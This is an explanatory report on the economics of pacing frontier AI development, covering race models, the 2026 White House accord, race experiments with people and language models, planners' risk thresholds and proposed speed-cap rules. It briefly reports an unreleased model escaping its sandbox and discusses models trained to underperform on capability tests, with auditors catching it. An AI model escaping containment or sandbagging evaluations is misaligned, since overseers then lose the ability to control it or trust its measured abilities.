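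Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms grow more quickly without risk. If the threshold in the example rose at three quarters of full speed, both boundaries would halve, to 2.5 and 10 percent a year. Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race. A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a technique that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, without raising the threshold, can turn a pacing industry into a racing one.

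Developers also have to start early enough, because those that would slow down at an early stage may refuse to once capabilities are far ahead of safety. In the example, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 10 percent a year would pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because the growth they gave up and the risk they ran while waiting would outweigh the benefit of the safe period afterwards.

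The analysis so far assumed that each firm could see how fast its rival was going. In practice, developers have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks an agreement can then race for the length of the lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built up. In the top row of the table, pacing fails at any lag, and in the bottom row it can last at any lag. In the middle row, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. The limit in the example is about 3.3 years at a hazard of 10 percent, but only about eight months at 6 percent, where pacing is barely better than racing. Outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

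The model has only two firms, which agree on the hazard, and a threshold that rises at the same speed however much they spend on safety. Real developers disagree about the danger. Amodei and Jensen Huang, for example, would probably put the industry in different rows of the table. A firm that thinks racing is nearly harmless has no reason to join an agreement that its rival considers vital.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

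A company might also slow down alone, hoping that others will follow. Gan estimated the effect by limiting one of the three developers to putting a small share of its compute into research and letting the other two choose their best responses. When no developer is limited, all three put 50 percent of their compute into research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three used the restrained share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
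|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, one developer slows almost to a stop by adopting the share that a common rule would set. Its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three developers would achieve. Most of the drop comes from the restrained developer's own research becoming safer. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for about 4 of the 18 points.

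Under Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's takeoff lasts 69 months, compared with about 20 for its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1 percent. A board with a duty to shareholders would find it hard to approve such a slowdown.

When one developer slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which has two opposite effects. It has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it is inclined to slow down. But as long as its chance of winning is below one half, an increase in that chance also makes each month it gains more valuable for winning, which inclines it to hurry.

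When N developers have equal research shares and one makes a small cut, its rivals' response depends on W/B, the prize divided by the value of each developer's existing business. They slow down if W/B is greater than N(N - 2) and speed up if it is smaller. This threshold is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five. In a crowded industry, one company's restraint is therefore likely to make the others speed up unless the prize is worth many times their existing businesses. Gan's baseline has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals do not respond to a very small cut, although they slow down after a large one.

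In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot later reward a rival's restraint with its own or punish a breach. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can do both. Gan's result therefore applies best to restraint that rivals cannot see or do not trust. It may be too pessimistic about a developer that slows down publicly, lets outsiders confirm it and makes clear that it will speed up again if nobody follows.

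### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator provides a further check, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

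The accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted the phrase "morally binding" and noted that federal legislation might follow.

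The accord does not limit speed. In Gan's model it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged, so developers still put 50 percent of their compute into research and takeoff still lasts 18 months. Audits can lower the risk only by making developers do more safety work or do it better. If audits doubled every developer's safety share to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, even though developers would raise their research share to 59 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule would lower the probability to 5 percent.

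Better safety work would help more. If audits made safety research twice as productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability would fall to 32 percent. But developers would respond by moving all their remaining compute into research, which would bring the probability to 44 percent, still far below 75 percent. Turning the four layers into law, which the accord's text mentions as a possibility, would make them enforceable but would leave each company free to choose its speed.

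Gan modeled what might follow if audits changed the amount or quality of safety work, but not the audits themselves. The analysis therefore cannot show whether an auditor would notice a dangerous model, or whether failing the audit would delay that model's release, which would slow the developer directly. It also leaves out revenue from customers, although a developer that cuts its research has more compute to serve them. Including that revenue might make restraint less costly, at least until customers left for a better model.

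Audits could also affect the pace if rivals learned the results, because each would find out sooner whether the others were speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* helps to explain why this would make an agreement to pace easier to sustain at intermediate hazards. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Its regular meetings might provide the same information, but Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

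### Race games with simulated and human players

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who tend to copy strategies that have earned others a lot, whereas the economic models assume that each firm works out its best choice. Pairs of developers race through a series of rounds, with a small income in each round and a large prize at the end. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe one skips them and moves s times as fast, but it may be caught and lose the round's income, and may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

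When the prize is close, it matters far more than the income from each round. The outcome then depends on p, the probability that an always-unsafe developer suffers a setback. Developers as a group earn more if all are safe when p is above 1 - 1/s, but safe behaviour tends to spread only when p is above 1 - 1/(3s). The factor of 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half at best.

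If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers end up unsafe even though they would earn more if all were safe, so regulation raises welfare. Above 78 percent, developers are mostly safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, forcing them to be safe lowers welfare, because the gains from extra speed outweigh the losses from setbacks.

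When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and developers can be too cautious. At some fairly low setback probabilities, they choose the safe option even though they would earn more if they all took the risk. Closer monitoring then lowers welfare, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking instead.

This model measures welfare as the developers' average earnings. It ignores effects on people outside the race, even in the version where a setback hurts everyone in it. The warning against regulation therefore applies to risks such as a failed product, and is a poor guide to a catastrophe that would harm the public.

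When the prize was close, the developers who copied their opponents made no difference to the two thresholds, because they respond one round late and by then an unsafe opponent has a lead that wins it the entire prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms keep earning profits, so a rival that speeds up later can still hurt a firm that broke an agreement. So whether the threat of retaliation can restrain AI developers depends heavily on whether a short lead decides the race.

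*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people recruited online. Two participants played competing companies and chose Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more points in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner could then lose all its points, with a probability proportional to how often it had played Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

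Two companies that always played Safe could expect 59 points each over an average race. If both always played Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Participants often played Unsafe even in the group with the highest risk.

The researchers registered in advance their predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. An exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who were behind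 also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

A pledge between developers would have to overcome any tendency to match a rival's recklessness. A stylised game can show that people with fixed incentives have this tendency, but not how likely a real company is to act the same way. The participants could not negotiate and risked only their own winnings, so the experiment left out the agreements that might prevent a race and the harm to others that makes a race a public concern. Because Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect only after their planned tests had failed, another experiment should test it directly before anyone relies on it.

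Testing policies on language models would be cheaper than testing them on people, but the models would need to play as people do. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the two-player game and compared 420 records of the models' first five rounds with 340 from people. People played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

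GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent was close to the human average, but it played differently. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model predicting people's choices, but 7 percent in the model predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

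Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. This model, which was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. How well the seven models understood the game is therefore unknown.

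The models' play also depended heavily on instructions. Among the models tested with a range of personalities, replacing the most cautious personality with the most risk-tolerant one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. A government that simulated a race with language models could get almost any level of restraint by changing the model or the prompt, so the simulation would be weak evidence that real developers would keep a pledge.

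## Deciding whose gains and losses the planner counts

So far, "too fast" has meant faster than the developers would go if they set one pace to maximise their joint profit. Gan's common rule uses this standard, which leaves out customers' gains from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the developers. A government would normally count at least its own citizens, and a planner for the world would count everyone. The preferred pace depends on who is counted, because each wider group adds both people who would benefit from transformative AI and people a catastrophe would harm.

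### Four standards

A small extension of Gan's hurdle, made here for illustration, shows what changes. Suppose that AI arriving safely would bring a planner's group gains worth G. A catastrophe would destroy those gains and also everything the group already has, worth E. A month of delay shrinks the gains by a fraction d but leaves E alone. The month lowers cumulative hazard by V, which is worth V × (G + E), and loses d × G. The planner accepts the month if V is at least

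d × G / (G + E)

In Gan's common rule, everything at stake arrives with the AI, so E is zero and the hurdle equals the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. Counting customers' gains would make G larger but leave the hurdle unchanged, because delay both postpones and protects G, and the two effects cancel. The hurdle changes only if the planner counts things that people already have, or if people lose more by waiting than the discount rate accounts for.

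| Standard | Gains counted | Losses counted | Effect on the hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' joint profit** | Prize and existing businesses | The same | 0.25% a month |
| **National planner** | Benefits to one country, including any advantage over others | That country's citizens | Lower for citizens' losses, higher for foreign rivalry |
| **Global planner, people now alive** | Benefits to everyone living, including longer lives | Everyone living | Lower for existing lives, higher for deaths during the delay |
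| **Global planner, future generations too** | Benefits to everyone, for as long as civilisation lasts | The whole future | Close to zero |

Profit calculations leave out the fact that some people now alive will die before the benefits arrive. If they have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent die each year, or 0.21 percent a month. Adding this to Gan's discount rate raises d to about 0.46 percent a month. If E is zero, a planner acting for people now alive would go slightly faster than the developers' joint profit requires. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff under this planner would last between 55 and 69 months. If E is more than about 83 percent of G, the same planner would go more slowly than the developers' common rule requires.

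A planner who also counts future generations has much less reason to hurry. Those people will not die while waiting for AI, and a month's delay takes away a negligible part of the time they would have to enjoy it. Unless the planner discounts their welfare heavily, d is close to zero. The planner then accepts delay for as long as it makes catastrophe less likely. Even so, the planner might not wait forever, because delay can stop helping, or start to do harm, while the hurdle is still zero.

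### Two national planners

National planning ends the race among a country's own developers and leaves the race between countries. Gan's results for two developers can illustrate this, although Gan does not apply them to countries. Suppose that two equally advanced countries each run their AI industry as a single developer:

| Who sets the pace | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
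|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three private developers** | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two countries** | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **One common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two national planners cut most of their capability research but still face a more than 50% chance of catastrophe. The risk stays high because each planner ignores half of the hazard its research creates and can take the prize from the other.

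The illustration assumes that each country has only as much compute as one private developer had and spends 5 percent of it on safety. The prize is worth three times each country's existing AI business, and a head start helps a country as much as it helped a company. It also assumes that a catastrophe in either country destroys what both have at stake, and that total hazard at a given research share is the same for two developers as for three. If each developer instead added its own hazard, the two-country hurdle would be 7.5 percent, and Gan's figures imply a catastrophe probability between 40 and 60 percent.

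These planners' most important omission is citizens, since they count only the prize and their AI businesses. Suppose each country's citizens would lose as much in a catastrophe as the country expects to gain from AI, so that E equals G. The national hurdle then halves to 2.5 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to just under 33 percent. But the hurdle for a planner of both countries also halves, to 0.125 percent, so at any given pace the national planner still requires 20 times as much added safety as the joint planner before accepting a month's delay.

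Counting citizens makes national planners more careful, but not careful enough. They fall further short once people in countries outside the race are considered. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so a planner who counts only Americans leaves out about 96 percent of the people a global catastrophe would kill.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Rivalry can lead countries to deploy AI that each expects to make it worse off. David Tan derived the conditions in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using two rivals who might be states or companies. Whoever deploys AGI first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability q the AGI is safe and creates value A, of which the other rival, the follower, gets a share s. Otherwise each of them loses C. Their expected payoffs are

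leader: (1 - s)qA - (1 - q)C - I

follower: sqA - (1 - q)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 - q)C, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. The rival prefers to lead once A exceeds I/((1 - 2s)q), however large C is. The leader expects to gain from deploying only if A exceeds (I + (1 - q)C)/((1 - s)q). A planner for both rivals adds the two payoffs and so counts C twice, which makes its threshold (I + 2(1 - q)C)/q.

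Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe with probability 80 percent, a catastrophe costs each rival 100, and the follower gets nothing if all goes well. These invented figures give three thresholds for A:

| Comparison | Value of AGI above which deployment is preferable |
|---|---|
| **Leading against following** | 12.5 |
| **Leading against no deployment by anyone** | 37.5 |
| **Both rivals' total against no deployment** | 62.5 |

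If AGI is worth 20, the leader's expected payoff is -14 and the follower's is -20, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range of AGI values from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". Between 37.5 and 62.5, the leader expects to gain, but the two rivals together expect to lose.

Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium in this interval, as in the dangerous version of the two-company race. If neither rival deploys, both get zero, which is better than -14, so a rival that trusts the other to wait should wait too. Tan, however, assumes that the other side is already accelerating. For C to cancel, the other side must also be about to deploy something equally dangerous. If it would have spent another year on safety, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe and C matters again.

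The algebra in the May 2026 draft needs several corrections, but the main idea still holds. The printed condition for the interval to exist includes the value of AGI, which cancels out of the comparison. The correct condition is that C exceeds sI/((1 - 2s)(1 - q)), so any positive C is enough if the follower gets nothing. The draft also subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order when it measures the interval. With the order reversed, the interval does widen as C rises, by 0.25 for each extra unit of C in the example.

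In another proposition, Tan states that rivals always deploy below the planner's threshold, but proves this only for a follower's share close to zero. In the example, it fails once the follower gets 40 percent, as Tan's formula for sharing the prize implies. The formula supports assuring countries of a large share of the benefits, since that gives them less reason to deploy first.

Tan's other remedy is a charge of twice C on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI. In the example, this raises the rivals' threshold from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5. Contrary to the draft's claim, the incentive to deploy at a private loss remains, because the charge also raises the leader's break-even point, to 87.5. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin.

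Even the planner's threshold is too low for a real planner. It is the point at which deploying AGI stops being worse than not deploying it, and a planner who could make AGI safer by waiting might wait well beyond that point. The threshold also includes only the two rivals' gains and losses. If the rest of the world would lose 300 in a catastrophe, including that loss raises the threshold in the example from 62.5 to 137.5.

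### Whether a planner would slow down

All of this assumes that a planner would want a slower pace than the race produces, which depends on how dangerous the race is. In Gan's model, a month of delay at racing speed is worth 8.3 percent in the baseline, but only 0.63 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, and 0.31 percent if it is 5 percent. The planner for people now alive has a hurdle of 0.46 percent when E is zero, so it would slow the race if the probability were 10 percent and speed it up if it were 5 percent. When E equals G, the hurdle is 0.23 percent, so the planner would slow the race in both cases.

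Much therefore depends on G/(G + E), the fraction of everything at stake that AI would add. A planner who could only launch AI now or never would launch it if the probability of catastrophe were below this fraction.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones estimated how large a risk of extinction could be worth accepting for the higher consumption AI brings. In the paper's simpler model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio starts at about six.

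How long the ratio takes to reach ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. At γ = 1, the ratio is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, measured as a multiple of today's level. It reaches ten once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the ratio is one less than seven times consumption. Consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the target ratio is five, which the United States has already passed, so the planner never turns the AI on.

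Jones also considered a single risk taken at launch, and calculated the highest probability of extinction that a planner should accept:

| | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies hardly any risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both save lives, so extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

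Counting future generations can raise or lower these limits. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without health gains, but rose from 30 to 91 percent with them. If everyone from then on lives twice as long, the benefit is nearly as large as the value of the future that extinction would destroy. That argument works only against refusing AI permanently, because a delay of a few years postpones the health gains for people alive at the time but takes nothing from later generations.

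A planner should not necessarily launch as soon as the risk falls below its limit. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that the calculation applies once it cannot. If AI carries a 20 percent risk today and two years of work would halve it, a planner whose limit is 29 percent should usually still wait.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast society should adopt a technology with large benefits and large costs. According to Jones, they show that delay can be optimal if the costs are partly irreversible.

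Suppose a technology is worth 100 in total, a year's delay loses 10 of that, and there is a 30 percent chance that the technology does harm worth 200. After a year, everyone will know whether it is harmful. Adopting it now is worth 40 on average, while waiting and adopting it only if it proves safe is worth 63. Now suppose that society could withdraw a harmful technology after one year, having gained 10 and suffered harm worth 20. Adopting now would then be worth 67 on average, which is better than waiting. This reasoning favours gradual adoption, starting where mistakes are easiest to undo. It is less useful for deciding whether to build a system that nobody could withdraw.

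*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the best-known case for a planner who would move faster. Bostrom considers people now alive and compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal condition. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

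Bostrom's figure is again G/(G + E), with 1,360 extra years as the gain and 40 as the existing stake. Jones's limits are much lower because he assumes smaller health gains and a falling value of consumption. Bostrom also values the 1,400th year of life as much as the coming year, though he later relaxes this assumption. He compares launching now with never launching, but few supporters of a speed cap propose never launching.

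When Bostrom allows for delay, his planner usually waits. A simplified version of his calculation, without discounting, shows how the length of the wait depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. Suppose launching today carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent of its current level each year, life expectancy is highest if people wait about nine years, until the risk is about 19 percent. After that, another year's ordinary deaths outweigh the added safety. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait only about four years, because by then little risk is left to remove. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because more people would die during a delay than the added safety would save.

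Bostrom's tables show the same pattern, with most delays under ten years. Gan's common rule lengthens takeoff by 51 months, so the two are closer than they seem from the 97 percent figure.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build AGI, when researchers can study the actual system. His planner therefore often moves quickly to that point and then pauses for months or a few years before deployment. This assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until someone deploys it, but in Gan's model, training a more capable system is itself dangerous. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August 2026 is also a reason to doubt that the danger begins with deployment.

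A planner who counted only living people would still have to decide how to weigh their interests against each other. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people would. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. Bostrom also planned to analyse the case where future generations count, which would probably lengthen the delay, but he wrote in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this work "might never get done".

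*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers the long-term case and argues that concern for survival should typically favour faster technological development. In its basic model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If civilisation must pass through a stage where that chance is 1 percent, spending 30 years there gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe overall, while moving twice as fast and spending 15 years there gives 14 percent. Stopping at that stage makes catastrophe certain eventually. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

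This case concerns state hazard, whereas the effect of speed on step hazard is ambiguous. Doing a dangerous experiment sooner changes only the date if its risk is fixed, but speed raises the total risk if experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once. According to a passage of the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), these opposing effects can make the safest growth rate finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in their 2025 abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

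Their conclusion differs from Gan's mainly because the two assume that safety improves in different ways. They give a counterexample to their own result, in which protective policies and tools improve over time regardless of technology. Speeding up technology can then turn a future with some chance of survival into one with none. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up this way, at a steady monthly rate, so delay helps. If safety research depended mostly on having better AI to study and work with, delay would help much less.

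The argument for growth also concerns technology as a whole, whereas a cap on frontier AI would leave vaccines and most other protective technologies free to advance, except where they depend on the delayed AI. And wealth brings this benefit only if someone chooses safety on society's behalf. An AI race is an example of the problem raised by a commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, who objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes.

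### Whether developers already bear the losses

Another reason to doubt that a planner would slow the race is that developers would be among a catastrophe's victims. If AI killed everyone, their executives would lose their profits and their lives, so they already have a strong reason to avoid recklessness. On this view, developers go fast because they think the risk is low or the benefits are large, and a planner with the same beliefs would choose much the same pace. Governments may even slow AI too much, since a politician can win credit for slowing it while the loss of its benefits is spread across the whole world.

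Fear of death does slow developers down. In the extended formula, executives who stand to lose as much as they stand to gain have half the hurdle of executives who think only of profit. For three racing developers, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 4.1 percent a month. But the hurdle also halves for a planner who shares their fear. The ratio between the two hurdles stays at 33 because it depends on the hazard each developer leaves to others and the prize it can take from its rivals.

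Executives also have a different balance of gains and losses from the public. The founder of a winning company could gain a fortune and great power, while most people would gain cheaper services and better medicine. Both would die in a catastrophe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concluded that "selfish actors who value their own survival" should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

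Lobbying is a rough test of the claim that private and public interests nearly coincide. We would expect developers to press for limits on everyone if they felt trapped in a race, but not if they were content with the pace. Several leading developers pressed for common limits in 2026, which counts against the claim. This evidence is not decisive, because a rule might also protect established companies from newcomers. Beliefs about risk matter too, since an executive who thinks the risk is 1 percent and one who thinks it is 30 percent would disagree about the pace even if neither had a rival.

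### When a national planner helps

A national planner improves on private racing most clearly when all the serious competitors are in one country. It can then count all the hazard and has no foreign rival to win a prize from, so its hurdle in Gan's model falls to that of the common rule.

A large national lead has some of the same effect. With the baseline contest sensitivity, a month's delay lowers a country's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points if the two countries are evenly matched, but by only about 0.4 points if it is three years ahead. The lead has this effect only if the planner uses it for safety and counts its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits. It also helps if the rival can see the slowdown. In Gan's model, when two competitors are equal, a small slowdown by one leads the other to slow down too.

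National planning makes an international race worse if governments care much more than companies do about being first. In the two-country illustration, raising the value of the prize alone cannot bring the hurdle above 8.0 percent a month, just below the 8.3 percent of three private developers. But the hurdle passes 8.3 percent if a head start is decisive enough, with a contest sensitivity above about 13 percent a month. At that sensitivity, a year's lead multiplies a country's odds of winning by 4.7 instead of 2.5. A president who believes that "whoever wins with AI wins" may well see the contest that way. If E equals G in each country, the threshold rises to about 27 percent a month, so a government that takes its citizens' losses seriously can believe the contest is much more decisive before it becomes more dangerous than the companies it replaced.

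A separate danger is that a government that merged three companies could combine their chips, whereas the illustration gave each country the compute of one company. In Gan's model, tripling the compute makes progress about 1.7 times as fast if the research share and level of capability stay the same. The planner would have to cut the research share by two thirds to return to the old pace.

Governments' confidence in their own safety work can also speed up a race between them. In Tan's model, a country that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which gets stronger the more damage a catastrophe would do. In the earlier example, a country that put its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 would want to lead if AGI had any value at all, because leading would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, enough to cover the full cost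 of deployment. Both governments may think their own AGI is safer, even though at most one can be right, and then both will hurry to deploy.

Secrecy makes such beliefs harder to correct. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.

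## Choosing what a speed cap limits and how it is observed

A speed cap needs a rule that someone can check, but no instrument directly measures the speed of AI development. Test scores are the obvious substitute, though the size of an improvement depends on how the scores are compared. A model that improves from 80 to 90 percent on a test has halved its errors, and so has one that improves from 90 to 95 percent. Under a cap of ten points a year, the second improvement would count as half the size of the first, while under a cap on how fast errors fall, the two would count as equal. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure has this weakness because none is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

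Measures also give different results for past progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024 on the research group's own capabilities index, but by 40 percent in October 2024 on a measure of how long a task AI can complete. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration. A regulator can use such measures to detect that progress has sped up, but they are a poor basis for a law requiring it to be 20 percent slower, because whether the law had been met would depend on the metric.

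A cap therefore has to act on something that drives progress, such as compute, or on the danger that progress creates.

### Five rules and how developers could evade them

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. It lists four options. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) wrote each as a constraint on how a developer uses its compute, and added a pause during which the freed compute goes to safety research.

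| Rule | Example | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause, all compute to customers** | 100% of compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| **Pause with safety research** | 45% serves customers, 55% goes to safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute does safety research |
| **Minimum compute shares** | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | How the developer divides its compute, and the safety work it publishes |
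| **Lag on research models** | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model each research project uses |
| **Risk ceiling** | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

A pause in which all compute serves customers is the easiest to check, because any training run breaks it. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready. A developer could evade it by disguising research as customer use, for example by having an outside firm generate training data with the developer's model and then buying that data. The group would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Developers could still stockpile data for later, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The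 pause also does not set how fast development would go once it resumed, when the developer would have more chips.

Moving the freed compute to safety research makes better use of the time. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so it continues at half speed when customers get all the compute. If safety research gets 55 percent of compute, learning runs at 2.16 times its normal speed, more than four times as fast as in the pause where customers get it all. But safety researchers also train and test models, so an inspector can no longer treat every training run as a violation. Someone has to decide which runs are safety research, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because most research mixes safety and capability work.

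Its solution, which it applies to minimum compute shares, is to make developers publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety compute, with limited exceptions. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for the research alone but share the benefit with every rival. Inspectors would then need to check only that the work was public. But safety researchers often need to work on a company's most advanced systems, and the company may keep those systems out of any experiment it has to publish. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raising it to 25 percent once the exceptions work well.

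Minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under Gan's formulas, this lengthens an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which reduces the 33 months to about 28.

With a research share of 5 percent, most of the added time comes early. The first half of the capability index takes about 29 months instead of 15, and the second half takes 4 months instead of 3. Yet three quarters of the full-speed danger is in the second half. The AI Futures Project lists this mismatch as a defect of any constant share.

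Minimum shares also limit only the fraction of compute that goes to research. A developer whose research share fell from 50 to 5 percent could return to its old pace by acquiring ten times as many chips. A regulator would have to watch total compute and raise the minimum shares as it grew, which is one reason the group wants regular tests of developers' internal models. Developers might train models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could usually detect this, for instance by training a model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

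The customer minimum matters because, under a safety minimum alone, racing developers in Gan's (2026) model moved all their other compute into capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up the compute that safety work needs. In the baseline, customers should give it up, provided that compute freed from capability research at the end of takeoff can serve them immediately. Delayed capabilities would then hurt them more than a temporary loss of service. Using customers' compute for safety work, mostly early in takeoff, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability.

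The answer changes if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because slowing it then causes little delay. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure probably includes safety work and internal use as well as capability research, so it suggests, but does not establish, that research should be slowed.

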